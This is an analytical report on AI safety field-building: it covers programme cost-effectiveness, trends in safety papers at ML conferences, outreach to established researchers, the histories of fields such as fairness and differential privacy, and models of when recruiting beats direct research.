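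A 20% annual discount has the same effect as a 20% chance each year that transformative AI arrives, which would give a median arrival time of about three years. But CAIS based its figure mainly on how fast new topics grow, so someone who accepts that argument should add the risk that transformative AI arrives first. The combined discount is about 24% a year with a twelve-year median, close to CAIS's default, and about 43% with a two-year median, which favours working researchers much more strongly.

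### What the models assume

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes its assumptions as "first-pass guesses". Most were second-hand estimates made after a moment's thought, which the modellers then adjusted for consistency and for differences between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. The modellers hadn't been able to discuss the Atlas Fellowship's figures with its key organisers. The models count only technical safety research as a benefit, so they exclude the value of a course that produces a good regulator.

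The most important guess is how relevant each research topic is to AI safety. CAIS considers work on trojans ten times as relevant as work on adversarial robustness, and work on stopping AI systems from seeking power a hundred times as relevant. Reasonable disagreements about these weights could change a programme's estimated benefit a thousandfold. CAIS estimated how far a programme changed people's research topics by asking practitioners for their views. It recommended that future assessments compare participants' publications before and after the programme with those of a control group.

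A commenter was surprised that a social could produce about half a research year per attendee, especially as CAIS counted anyone who stayed for more than five minutes. The figure is more plausible than it sounds because the model counts professors and important topics many times over, so a small change in one professor's work can add up to half a research year. The social's effect would have to be about 200 times smaller to match the student group's score, and the workshop's about 24 times smaller. But these effects are guesses, and given how the modellers chose their inputs, either could be that far off.

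Other commenters questioned the comparison with paying researchers directly. One asked how a year of one scientist's salary could buy 84 research years. The modellers explained that they had assumed a scientist ten times as able as average, working on a topic ten times as relevant as the standard, which gives 100 research years before small reductions for timing and productivity. Another looked for the tenfold ability in the published code and found every ability setting equal to one. A third asked which inputs came from evidence the programmes had collected and which from CAIS's own views. The models are therefore more useful for finding out what a funder's decision depends on than for choosing between programmes with similar scores.

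### Who writes safety papers now

Many researchers have taken up safety topics without joining a safety organisation. In 2026 BlueDot Impact funded a project that used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine learning conferences. The model used each paper's title and abstract to put it in one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers as AI safety.

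| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The project also searched the papers' full texts for affiliations with safety organisations, fellowships and funders on a list, or acknowledgements of them. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a tie. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers it could retrieve did. The search could have missed organisations that weren't on the list and acknowledgements in an appendix. But even if it missed half of the papers with ties, more than two-thirds of the 2026 papers would still have had none.

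The project team concludes that field-builders should focus more on improving the quality and relevance of existing researchers' work than on increasing the number of papers and people. The figures partly support this. If papers from outside the tracked organisations were as useful on average as papers from within them, making the outside papers a fifth more useful would add slightly more than the tracked organisations' entire output at these conferences. The outside papers may well be less useful on average, but that would also leave more room for improvement.

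However, the count doesn't show that established researchers changed direction. New doctoral students may have written many of the papers, and some authors without a recorded tie may have first heard about safety at a workshop or on a course. To find out, someone would have to trace the authors' earlier publications.

A title and abstract also can't show whether a result is correct, whether an AI company used it, or whether the authors would have done the same work under another name. The boundary between safety and related subjects such as truthfulness is unclear, and vocabulary has changed since 2019. A classifier could miss older safety papers that use different terms, which would make the growth look faster than it was.

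### Evidence on mid-career researchers

Conversations can change some researchers' minds. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the risks of advanced AI. Nearly all were chosen from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML. Of the 55 who discussed whether they might work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, but almost all of them said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or an incentive. Those who weren't interested often had other priorities or thought they lacked the right skills.

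Five or six months later, 51% of those who responded said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. None of that 15% had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so stated interest may be a poor guide to whom to approach. The interviews took place before ChatGPT, when fewer researchers took advanced AI seriously, so the same conversation might go differently today.

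Gates later founded Arkose, a nonprofit that offered calls to experienced machine learning researchers and engineers. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose spoke with 311 people. Nearly all of them had only one call, and calls averaged 37 minutes. Arkose emailed 200–500 people a week, and 2.3% responded. About half of those who had a call gave feedback straight afterwards, and 78% of them said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety.

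The gain was usually small. In an earlier funding appeal based on 223 calls, Arkose said the calls most often brought people's involvement forward by one to three months. Only 12 people had answered its six-month survey by then. Five of them had applied for jobs because of the call, and three had done research they wouldn't otherwise have done. Arkose argued that a gain of one to three months was a great outcome for a professor. That is reasonable if the professor goes on to do research, but "involvement" could also mean reading a few papers.

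Arkose advertised a cost of about $1,000 per call. Its main grant was $683,000, or about $2,200 for each of the 311 calls, though the money also paid for a website and other services. If everyone who said a call sped up their involvement gained two months, and nobody else gained anything, the calls would have brought forward about 21 years of involvement in total, at roughly $33,000 for each year. That is less than a researcher's salary, but it would be expensive if the involvement was mostly reading rather than research. Arkose closed in 2025 because it couldn't raise more money, and funders gave it little or no explanation.

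Professors who only have to change topic face fewer obstacles than people who have to change jobs, because they can avoid the hiring process. Of the 18 experienced professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, seven could no longer justify the effort, and five had started their own projects.

### Whether the change is real and lasting

Critics of this route worry that researchers will relabel their existing work as safety research. A group that has worked on adversarial robustness for years can add a sentence about advanced AI to its abstracts and apply for safety money. Relabelling probably accounts for some of the growth in conference papers, but it can't easily explain all of it. Papers on testing for dangerous capabilities, on deception by AI systems and on monitoring them have gone from almost none to 142, though that is only 6% of the total. Interpretability and adversarial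 robustness, which both have long histories outside AI safety, account for 41%. Funders can reduce the problem by asking what an applicant would do without the grant.

Academics also need publications, which may draw them towards topics that reviewers like. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers were about control, which means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it tries to. Five were about model organisms, which are models deliberately given a flaw so that researchers can study it. Safety researchers often publish such work as blog posts or reports, so the conference count exaggerates how neglected these topics are. A funder can ask for the missing topics directly. One of the two challenges in the AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* is stopping AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt.

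Researchers who move into AI safety for money may leave when it runs out. The American Council on Science and Health, summarising an early version of a study of American medical research grants, says that many recipients of targeted grants returned to their main interests afterwards. This matters less if transformative AI is close. If a professor received a three-year grant starting in 2027 and went back to an old topic in 2030, someone whose median estimate for transformative AI is two years away would see little loss. With longer timelines, a field-builder needs the professor to stay in AI safety, or at least to train students who stay.

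The same study, Myers's *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), offers the best evidence on how reluctant senior people are to move. It examined how scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health offered money for particular topics. Getting them to change direction even slightly took a great deal of money. A 2018 version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that a qualitatively small change required four times the usual funds, an extra $1 million a year. A topic's similarity to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than the size of the award. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

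Moving far from one's field also seems to make research less successful. Stein, Wang and colleagues analysed millions of papers and patents and found that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their earlier work. This "pivot penalty" has grown over the past five decades. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a reviewer for The Unjournal praised the data but thought the paper should have explored the benefits of pivoting more, and suggested other explanations for the penalty, such as rewards that take time to arrive.

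These findings may overstate how hard it is for machine learning researchers to change topic. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment and samples, while a machine learning researcher can often use the same computers and much of the same code. Myers also found that targeted grants attracted more productive scientists, whose productivity may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. It therefore makes sense to look for people whose current work is close to a safety problem. An expert on detecting unusual inputs could start on monitoring AI systems fairly quickly, whereas an expert on weather prediction might take as long as a new doctoral graduate.

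### A redirected professor and a new trainee

To compare the two routes, suppose again that an established contributor produces one unit of work a year and a research lead produces three. A professor's group produces three units a year. The professor spends a year finishing old projects and winning a three-year grant, then moves half of the group's work to safety. When the grant ends, the group has an even chance of returning to its old topic.

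The trainee is a new graduate who makes a first contribution after two years, then produces one unit a year and has a 20% chance of becoming a lead after eight years. The table gives the average total each would have produced if transformative AI arrived after two, five or fifteen years. The second row covers a professor who moves only a fifth of the group's work to safety, while the rest is only relabelled as safety or stays on the old topic.

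| | 2 years | 5 years | 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor who moves half the group's work | 1.5 | 5.3 | 12.8 |
| Professor who moves a fifth of it | 0.6 | 2.1 | 5.1 |
| New graduate | 0 | 3.0 | 15.8 |

The trainee overtakes the first professor after about ten years and the second after three and a half. These inputs are guesses, and a fast trainee could have a result within six months. Still, it is hard to eliminate the professor's lead at two years by changing the inputs, because even a small share of an existing group produces more than someone who is still applying for fellowships.

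Again assuming a constant yearly chance of arrival, the first professor averages 2.5 units over the first fifteen years with a two-year median, and the trainee averages 1.5. With a twelve-year median, the trainee is slightly ahead, at 9.6 units to 8.7. Counting the professor's students could easily erase that lead. A professor who stays in the field for fifteen years might see several doctoral students through safety theses, while a trainee who becomes a lead in the eighth year would have time for one or two.

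Redirecting an established researcher costs about as much as training a new one, once the trainee's later salary is included. An average Alignment Project grant, roughly $600,000, would pay for almost five Anthropic fellowships. But the grant covers salaries for the whole project, whereas somebody has to employ a fellow afterwards. If that job costs $150,000 a year, a fellowship and three years of work come to about $575,000. For that money, the first professor produces 5.3 units within five years, the trainee produces three, and the professor who moves only a fifth of the group's work produces 2.1. A funder choosing between them should therefore find out how much of the group's work will change, by reading its recent papers and asking which students will switch projects.

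## How long new research fields take to become institutions

A professor whose safety grant has run out has less reason to return to an old topic if AI safety has its own conferences, plenty of students and other funders. Such a field is institutionalised, meaning it can continue after its founders retire and its first donors lose interest. Of the investments compared at the start of this report, new subfields were estimated to take the longest to produce benefits, at ten to twenty years or more. The histories of other young fields help check that estimate and show which benefits come early.

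### Markers that can be dated

Fields become institutions gradually, so it helps to date eight particular events: the first workshop in the field's name, a regular conference or journal, a university course, a textbook, dedicated faculty posts, doctoral programmes, public funding that researchers can apply for every year, and use of the field's work by governments or industry. The order varies between fields. Faculty posts and doctoral programmes are hard to date in computing, because a university that wants an expert on fairness usually hires a professor of computer science, whose students earn computer science degrees.

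Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, is a common example of a field that grew fast. People often date it to a set of 2006 papers by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and their colleagues, which appear in the University of Toronto's *Relevant literature*. NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS, hosted a deep learning workshop in December 2007, and a 2009 ICML workshop recommended it to participants. The field got its own conference, ICLR, in May 2013. Its chairs, Bengio and LeCun, wrote in *International Conference on Learning Representations 2013* that researchers in the field had previously had no common venue. The textbook *Deep learning* (2016) took two and a half years to write, according to KDnuggets' *New Deep Learning Book Finished, Finalized Online Version Available* (2016).

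Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people unequally. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Algorithmic Fairness* dates the pioneering work to the early 2010s. In December 2014 NIPS hosted a one-day workshop, which mathbabe's *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014) describes as packed. The workshop series led to a separate conference in February 2018, for which ACM FAccT (2018) expected more than 450 people. The University of Utah had a course on the subject by autumn 2016. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan say in *About the book* that they each taught one a year later, and they turned their notes into a textbook that came out in 2023.

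Public money for fairness research arrived in 2019, when the National Science Foundation's *NSF Program on Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon* invited proposals. The foundation and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years, according to ASME's *National Science Foundation and Amazon Team up to Pursue Fairness*. In 2023, New York City began enforcing a law requiring bias audits of automated hiring tools.

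Differential privacy sets a mathematically provable limit on how much published statistics can reveal about any one person, usually by adding random noise. *Issues Encountered Deploying Differential Privacy* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Powazek, 2018) dates its invention to 2006. The US Census Bureau first used it in 2008, in a new product called OnTheMap. A textbook appeared in 2014, the same year Google first used the method. *Special issue on the theory and practice of differential privacy* (Gaboardi and Skinner, 2017) dates the first international workshop of that name to April 2015. The bureau later made differential privacy the main way of protecting answers to the 2020 census (National Academies, *Assessing the 2020 Census*, 2023).

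Adversarial machine learning studies how attackers fool AI systems and how to stop them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few changes to a spam email could get it past a filter. NIPS hosted a workshop in 2007, and a yearly workshop on AI and security reached its tenth edition in 2017. The first conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, announced in *2023 IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2022), took place in February 2023. Two more had followed by 2025, according to dblp's *Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML)*. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) set out standard terms for attacks and defences for the US standards agency NIST, and Vassilev (2025) updated them.

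Bioethics is older and developed outside computing. Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, by Luke Muehlhauser, describes how heart transplants and research scandals in the 1960s raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly preferred to avoid. Theologians and philosophers took them up instead. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but 84% of medical schools did by 1984.

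AI safety was slower to build institutions, at least if we count from the Singularity Institute's founding in 2000. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) opened at Berkeley in 2016, NIPS hosted a workshop on aligned AI in 2017, and Berkeley taught a course on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence in 2018. In 2023 the National Science Foundation opened a programme on safe learning systems, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, one of the first textbooks, came out in 2024. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI held its first conference in February 2025.

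AI governance has no agreed start date, because lawyers and political scientists studied automated decisions long before anyone used the term. In 2018 the field had a yearly conference on AI, ethics and society and NeurIPS's *Workshop on Ethical, Social and Governance Issues in AI*. The European Union adopted its AI Act while the field was still producing its reference works; *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* appeared in print the same year, 2024.

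In the table, a dash means that there is no clear date.

| Field | Start | Workshop | Conference or journal | Course | Textbook | Public funding | Government or industry use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 2006 | 2007 | 2013 | 2007 (summer school) | 2016 | — | 2013 |
| Algorithmic fairness | About 2011 | 2014 | 2018 | 2016 | 2023 | 2019 | 2023 |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2015 | — | A few by 2018 | 2014 | — | 2008 |
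| Adversarial machine learning | 2004 | 2007 | 2023 | — | About 2017 | — | 2024 |
| Bioethics | 1960s | — | 1971 | Electives by 1972 | 1979 | 1970s | 1970s |
| AI safety | 2000 | 2017 | 2025 | 2018 | 2024 | 2023 | 2023 |
| AI governance | — | 2018 | 2018 | — | 2024 (handbook) | — | 2024 |

The public funding column lists each field's first public funding, which may not last. The National Science Foundation has archived its fairness programme, and the UK AI Security Institute does not expect to repeat its large alignment funding call this year. Neither algorithmic fairness nor AI safety can yet rely on a dedicated public programme that opens every year.

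Academic markers also understate how organised AI safety is. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* describes how the community built its own system for training and funding people and publishing their results, partly because writing academic papers takes time that people with short timelines feel they don't have. MATS had trained several hundred fellows by the time the first textbook came out.

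### How much depends on the start date

AI safety got a workshop at a major machine learning conference in 2017, a textbook in 2024 and its own conference in 2025. That is 17, 24 and 25 years counting from 2000, but one, eight and nine years counting from the publication of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016. AI safety looks exceptionally slow for a computing field if the count starts in 2000, but typical if it starts in 2016.

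In other fields, too, the time to a first conference depends on the start date chosen. Biggio and Roli complain that many papers date adversarial machine learning to 2014, when work on fooling deep networks with invisible changes to images became well known. The field's first dedicated conference came nine years after that date but 19 years after the earlier spam research. Deep learning's seven years from breakthrough to conference would be 35 if we counted from Hinton's doctorate in artificial intelligence, which CIFAR's *Geoffrey Hinton* dates to 1978.

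That biography also shows that some of deep learning's institutions came before its supposed start. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded a programme on neural computation under Hinton from 2004 to 2013. By August 2007 the programme was running CIFAR's *Neural Computation & Adaptive Perception Summer School*, with tutorials by Hinton and Bengio. Funders estimating how long an investment takes should count from the first deliberate spending on the field, which usually gives a longer interval than counting from the first famous paper.

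### Fields that stalled

Every field in the table survived, so the table is biased towards quick results. Ben Snodin and Megan Kinniment studied ten fields that aim to develop a technology, such as fusion power, quantum computing and RNA vaccines, and included two that hadn't taken off. They called a field self-sustaining once it could attract money and expertise without relying on a particular small group of people or funders. Eight fields became self-sustaining, after 5, 16, 16, 17, 19, 26, 26 and 63 years, a median of 18. The other two had not done so after 31 and 40 years.

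With those two included, the median is between 19 and 26 years. Only one of the ten fields became self-sustaining within 15 years, and seven did within 30. These dates are rough because the investigators usually spent 10 to 20 hours on each field and often relied on judgement. The 63-year figure is for clean meat, counted from the first deliberate work on it around 1950. Counting from a 2005 plan to manufacture it at scale gives only eight years.

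Money alone did not get a field established. All eight successful fields had funding of at least about $2 million a year from sources that accepted a high risk of failure, but in some cases it came more than ten years before the field could sustain itself. The two fields that failed also had such funding for a decade or more. Unlike the successful fields, they had no early prototype and faced hostility from mainstream scientists. With only two failures, these differences could easily be a coincidence, or a result of choosing unusually ambitious fields as the failures.

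Muehlhauser's account of cryonics and molecular nanotechnology gives a possible reason for the hostility. Enthusiasts for both sought public attention before doing much technical work, and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields. Molecular nanotechnology is also one of Snodin and Kinniment's two failures, so the two studies partly rest on the same case. Still, AI safety's separate publishing system carries a similar risk if it leads machine learning researchers to dismiss the field. The rising share of safety papers at the main machine learning conferences suggests that this hasn't happened so far.

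Commercial interest probably sped up several of the computing fields. Google bought Hinton's neural network company in 2013, the year of the first ICLR. Google, Apple and Microsoft adopted differential privacy, which helped make the public more comfortable with data collection. AI safety also has commercial backing, because AI companies need their products to behave as intended. But companies can also pay for research that helps them avoid regulation, and a field funded this way could count as self-sustaining while doing little to reduce risk.

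These differences make it risky to copy any one field's schedule. *Establishing a research field in natural sciences*, a study meant to help animal advocates create new fields, concluded that one field's lessons are very hard to apply to another. The dates are more useful for ruling out plans than for making them. For example, no field in the table got a textbook within five years of its start, so a plan that needs one by 2030 for a subject invented this year would require unusually fast progress.

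### Miller's thirty to forty years

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller gave a much longer estimate in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thinks new, intellectually demanding fields usually take at least 30 to 40 years to mature. In his account, the founders' ideas are so compelling that talented young people adopt them and add details. It often takes another 20 to 30 years for a younger generation to develop serious criticisms or find common ground between rival founders. Miller could not think of anyone who had managed to speed this up.

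Miller put the age of AI alignment at 10 to 15 years and concluded that the field needed at least another 25 to 35. Subtracting its age from Miller's own estimate of 30 to 40 years in total leaves 15 to 30, so the conclusion is more pessimistic than Miller's figures imply. Even if the median forecast puts transformative AI twelve years away, the field would have less than a 50% chance of getting 15 years before it arrives.

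The computing fields don't refute Miller, because a field can be institutionalised without being intellectually mature. A mature field has broad agreement on its main problems and reliable ways to settle disputes, and its members can abandon founders' ideas that turn out to be wrong. A conference shows only that enough people want to meet. Quantum mechanics, for example, has had professors, textbooks and industrial uses for generations, but physicists still disagree about what it implies about reality.

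Differential privacy is the best counterexample to Miller, and it also shows how imprecise the word "mature" is. In 2015, nine years after differential privacy was invented, the organisers of a Caltech workshop wrote that it had matured into a rich theory but was slow to reach practice. When the Census Bureau tried to apply that theory to a whole national census, it found large gaps. Statisticians had no accepted way to use differential privacy with the kind of sample behind the bureau's main yearly survey. They also lacked a well-developed theory of what happens when an agency publishes some counts exactly and adds noise to others.

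The bureau also had little guidance on how to set epsilon, the parameter that determines how much privacy is given up. A higher epsilon makes statistics more accurate but less private. Experts in differential privacy had barely studied how to choose it, though it was one of the most important choices in using the method and officials were already making binding decisions. For one product, a committee looked at graphs of the trade-off, picked a value that gave enough accuracy, and then tripled it so that researchers could publish more from the same data without coming back for approval. The result was far above the values the method's inventors had in mind, which were well below one.

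Miller's mechanism also works faster in some subjects than in others. A young researcher can overturn a famous claim about privacy with a proof, or a claim about a defence against attackers by breaking it in an afternoon, without waiting for the founder to retire. Parts of AI safety are similar, such as testing whether a monitor catches a misbehaving model. But nobody can yet run a decisive test of whether a method would keep a vastly superhuman system under control, so founders' opinions matter more there and Miller's estimate is more plausible. The estimate is still an impression from watching other fields and isn't backed by a list of cases.

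A method can also reduce risk before its field is mature or institutionalised. The Census Bureau used differential privacy in OnTheMap two years after the method was invented, when the field had no textbook and few, if any, courses. But OnTheMap was a new product designed around modern privacy protection, and building it did little to prepare the bureau to change a census that dates back to 1790. For that, the bureau needed many trained people and couldn't find them. An AI company whose own staff invent a safety method could likewise adopt it within months, while regulators who wanted every company to use it would need inspectors, tools and standards.

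### What a textbook does, and when

A textbook makes it much easier to start a course. A lecturer who has never published on AI safety can teach from a book with exercises, but without one would have to choose and arrange the readings alone. The book's benefit therefore depends on how many lecturers want to teach the subject.

Bioethics shows how much demand matters. While medical schools did not require ethics courses, publishers had no market for bioethics textbooks and produced none. When schools began to require these courses, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* was available, and generations of doctors learned to think in terms of its four principles. If governments or professional bodies begin to require safety training for AI engineers, whichever book is available then could have similar influence. That influence would also make the first generation's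 mistakes harder to correct, which is part of Miller's worry.

Authors can deliver much of a textbook's benefit earlier by sharing drafts. *Fairness and machine learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) took six years to go from course notes to print, but it comes with course materials that include video tutorials going back to 2017. According to Hardt's own institute, lecturers have used the material in dozens of courses, and thousands of publications have cited the book. *Deep Learning* also appeared online before the printed book was ready.

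Suppose an author starts a textbook now, writes for two and a half years and waits another year for lecturers to adopt it. A new graduate who first meets AI safety in one of those lecturers' courses takes about two years to make a useful contribution, by the earlier estimate. The total lag is five and a half years, so the benefit keeps 15% of its value with a two-year median and 73% with a twelve-year median. If the author instead teaches from draft chapters within a year, the lag for those first students is three years, and the figures rise to 35% and 84%. Only a few students benefit that early, but the author loses little by teaching them.

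Four years after the differential privacy textbook came out, only a few universities taught the subject, typically within a single advanced computer science course. The Census Bureau, however, recruited mostly from mathematics, statistics and economics. Garfinkel and colleagues say that reading a textbook did not give people the expertise to write correct algorithms. A funder who pays for a textbook might therefore get more from it by also paying for a course with supervised exercises, taught in the departments from which governments and companies hire.

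### What a university centre does, and when

A centre provides posts, so people can spend years on a subject without finding a new grant for each project. It can produce work soon after it opens if it hires people who are already trained. The Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened at Georgetown University in 1971, had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. It grew that fast partly because bioethics drew on philosophers and theologians who already knew how to do research.

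The institute built a library, ran courses and edited an encyclopedia, but its greatest influence came later. Its early recruits wrote *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* and the Belmont Report, a set of ethical rules for research on people. Both appeared in 1979, eight years after the institute opened. When American courts and government commissions needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already done enough work that officials treated them as the experts. An AI governance centre could be valuable in the same way if a crisis leads a government to ask for a detailed plan within weeks.

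Official demand can also spread an idea quickly once people have worked it out. A survey in 1983 found ethics committees in 4.3% of larger American hospitals. A presidential commission then published a model law for setting them up, and by 1985 the share of hospitals with one had reportedly reached 60%. The two surveys may have covered different kinds of hospital, but that probably doesn't explain all of such a large increase.

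Muehlhauser estimates that early funders spent $10–20 million on bioethics between the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s. He suspects the field would have grown much more slowly without them, but is unsure. The funders were also lucky, since their workshops, centres and fellowships would have achieved less if doctors' organisations had wanted to keep control of medical ethics, as they did in Europe.

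A centre takes much longer to train researchers than to hire them. A doctoral student who joined CHAI in its first year and took the American median of 5.7 years would have finished around 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. If a donor agrees to fund a centre today, it might take two years to hire staff and open, five to produce work that governments use, and eight to produce its first doctoral graduates.

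| Benefit | Years from decision | Value kept, two-year median | Value kept, twelve-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshops, visitors and research by experienced staff | 2 | 50% | 89% |
| Work that governments use | 5 | 18% | 75% |
| First doctoral graduates | 8 | 6% | 63% |

Someone who expects transformative AI soon should therefore prefer a centre that opens with experienced people over one that plans to train its own. Hosting the centre in an existing university department would also shorten the two years of preparation.

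### A subfield begun in 2026

The founders of a new AI safety subfield could use existing fellowships, funders and conferences, as fairness researchers did when they held their workshop at NIPS. The table shows reasonable targets for them, based on the faster precedents. The last two columns give the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by each target date, and leave out the chance that the subfield fails for other reasons.

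| By the end of | Markers within reach | Precedents | Two-year median | Twelve-year median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | Workshop at a large conference, summer school, trial use by an organisation close to the inventors | Deep learning (1 year), OnTheMap (2 years) | 50% | 89% |
| 2031 | Yearly workshop, a few university courses, a one-off public grant call | Adversarial machine learning (4 years), fairness courses (about 5 years) | 18% | 75% |
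| 2036 | Its own conference, a textbook, first doctoral graduates, some official use | Deep learning and fairness conferences (about 7 years), differential privacy textbook (8 years) | 3% | 56% |

Permanent faculty posts, dedicated doctoral programmes and yearly public funding would probably take more than ten years to establish, though a single strong result could shorten that. In 1993, quantum computing consisted of scattered theoretical work. A year later, Peter Shor published an algorithm that would let a large quantum computer break widely used encryption, and by 1996 American government agencies were organising workshops and inviting research proposals. Funders can't schedule such a result, but they can pay for enough early workshops and trial projects that researchers are ready to build on one if it comes.

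## How growth in the field compounds, and what limits it

Growth in a new subfield can compound because some of the people trained in its first workshops and courses go on to run later ones, and some researchers' students go on to train others. If every ten researchers brought in two more each year, and the newcomers immediately did the same, a field of 100 people would gain 20 in its first year and 103 in its tenth. But recruits need training before they can recruit anyone else, and a field can run short of mentors, jobs or suitable people well before the tenth year.

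### Ord's case for growing first

Toby Ord argued for early growth long before writing *Broad Timelines*. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), he set out five considerations that affect when work is most useful. Only one of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting. People can't see distant threats clearly, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may find that they worked on the wrong part of it, or on something ordinary AI researchers would have solved anyway.

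The other four favour starting early. Course setting means working out which direction to take, and correcting a mistake early saves more effort. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability, such as those from a degree, which people can use for longer if they get them early. Growth is labour that produces more labour later. Serial depth applies to work that has to be done in sequence, such as building a skyscraper floor by floor.

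Ord concluded that people should spend the following decade mainly on course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. Growth depends less on predicting which problems will matter, because recruits can move to whichever ones do. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He also thought it plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later. These were rough judgements, and Ord called for quantitative models to check them.

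Ord's argument depended on having a lot of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median estimate for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, and so expected most of the risk to be 25 to 35 years away. If the median is instead twelve years away, growth has less time to compound. Nearsightedness is also a weaker reason to delay research, because researchers can now experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about.

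Even in 2014, Ord made exceptions for early research that helps a field grow, for instance by giving it academic credibility. One commenter added that a movement which only talks about research will attract people who like talking about research.

Ord later added another reason for early research, which came from Owen Cotton-Barratt. If the field is growing, an early catastrophe would arrive when few people had worked on preventing it, so each person's work would make more difference. Research done now is therefore a hedge against short timelines. Similar reasoning underlies Ord's more recent view that direct work deserves an extra multiplier while the field is small.

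### A model of people and money

Nuño Sempere and Philip Trammell built a mathematical model of the choice Ord described. In *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building* (Sempere and Trammell, 2021), a movement has people and money, and can use both for direct work or for recruiting. It can also invest money, and depending on the version, hire outsiders or ask members to earn money for the cause. Members leave at a constant rate d, so

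change in members per year = new recruits − d × current members

The movement chooses the mix that produces the most value from direct work over all future time. Later work is discounted at a yearly rate δ, which includes the annual chance that a catastrophe, a loss of funds or a change in members' values prevents the movement from achieving anything more.

Sempere and Trammell find that a patient movement's membership levels off, because departures rise in proportion to membership while each extra dollar or hour spent on recruiting brings in fewer people than the last. If a movement could never recruit more than 300 people a year and a tenth of its members left annually, it would stop growing at 3,000. Membership could keep rising if returns to recruiting fell slowly enough that money could always buy more recruits at a reasonable price.

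AI safety probably doesn't count as patient in this sense. The condition is

δ < r − γη

where r is the yearly return on investments, γ is the growth in labour productivity, and η measures how quickly extra direct work becomes less valuable. Suppose investments return 6% a year. A twelve-year median for transformative AI adds almost 6% to δ by itself, so even slow productivity growth would break the condition. A two-year median adds about 29%. The model also excludes movements that can noticeably lower δ by preventing a catastrophe, which is the whole purpose of AI safety. Its long-run results are therefore a poor guide to how the field should divide its time.

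The earlier working paper, Sempere's *Labor, Capital, and the Optimal Growth of Social Movements* (2021), is more useful on what a young movement should do. It suggests recruiting until the return on recruiting falls to the return on the movement's investments, for example from 10% a year to 6%. A movement too poor to reach that point would put nearly all its money into recruiting at first. In the long run, almost all members would end up either recruiting or doing direct work, according to the paper. A note in the draft says Trammell strongly suspected that more members leave than join without being recruited, which would favour direct work. Ord also puts growth first and direct work later. But someone who expects transformative AI soon has to compare recruiting with the research they could do before it arrives, and a simpler calculation is enough for that.

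### The break-even rule

Suppose a researcher can spend the next year either doing research or recruiting. Recruiting adds k researchers, who start producing results L years from now and each do as much research per year as the recruiter would have done. If T years remain before transformative AI, the recruits produce k × (T − L) years of research in total, and the recruiter gives up one. Recruiting is better if

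T > L + 1/k

With k = 0.5 and L = 3, it takes five years to make up for the year of research the recruiter loses. Recruiting adds half a researcher on average, so after three years of preparation, it takes two more years to make up the lost work.

The table gives the break-even time for other values. The three lags are the earlier estimates for someone starting a supervised project, for a new graduate and for an undergraduate.

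| Lag | k = 0.25 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.5 years | 2.5 years | 1.5 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 6 years | 4 years | 3 years | 2.5 years |
| 4 years | 8 years | 6 years | 5 years | 4.5 years |

Good recruiters gain little from recruiting even more people if the lag is long. Recruiting two undergraduates a year instead of one brings the break-even date forward by only six months, while recruiting people ready for a supervised project instead of undergraduates brings it forward by three and a half years.

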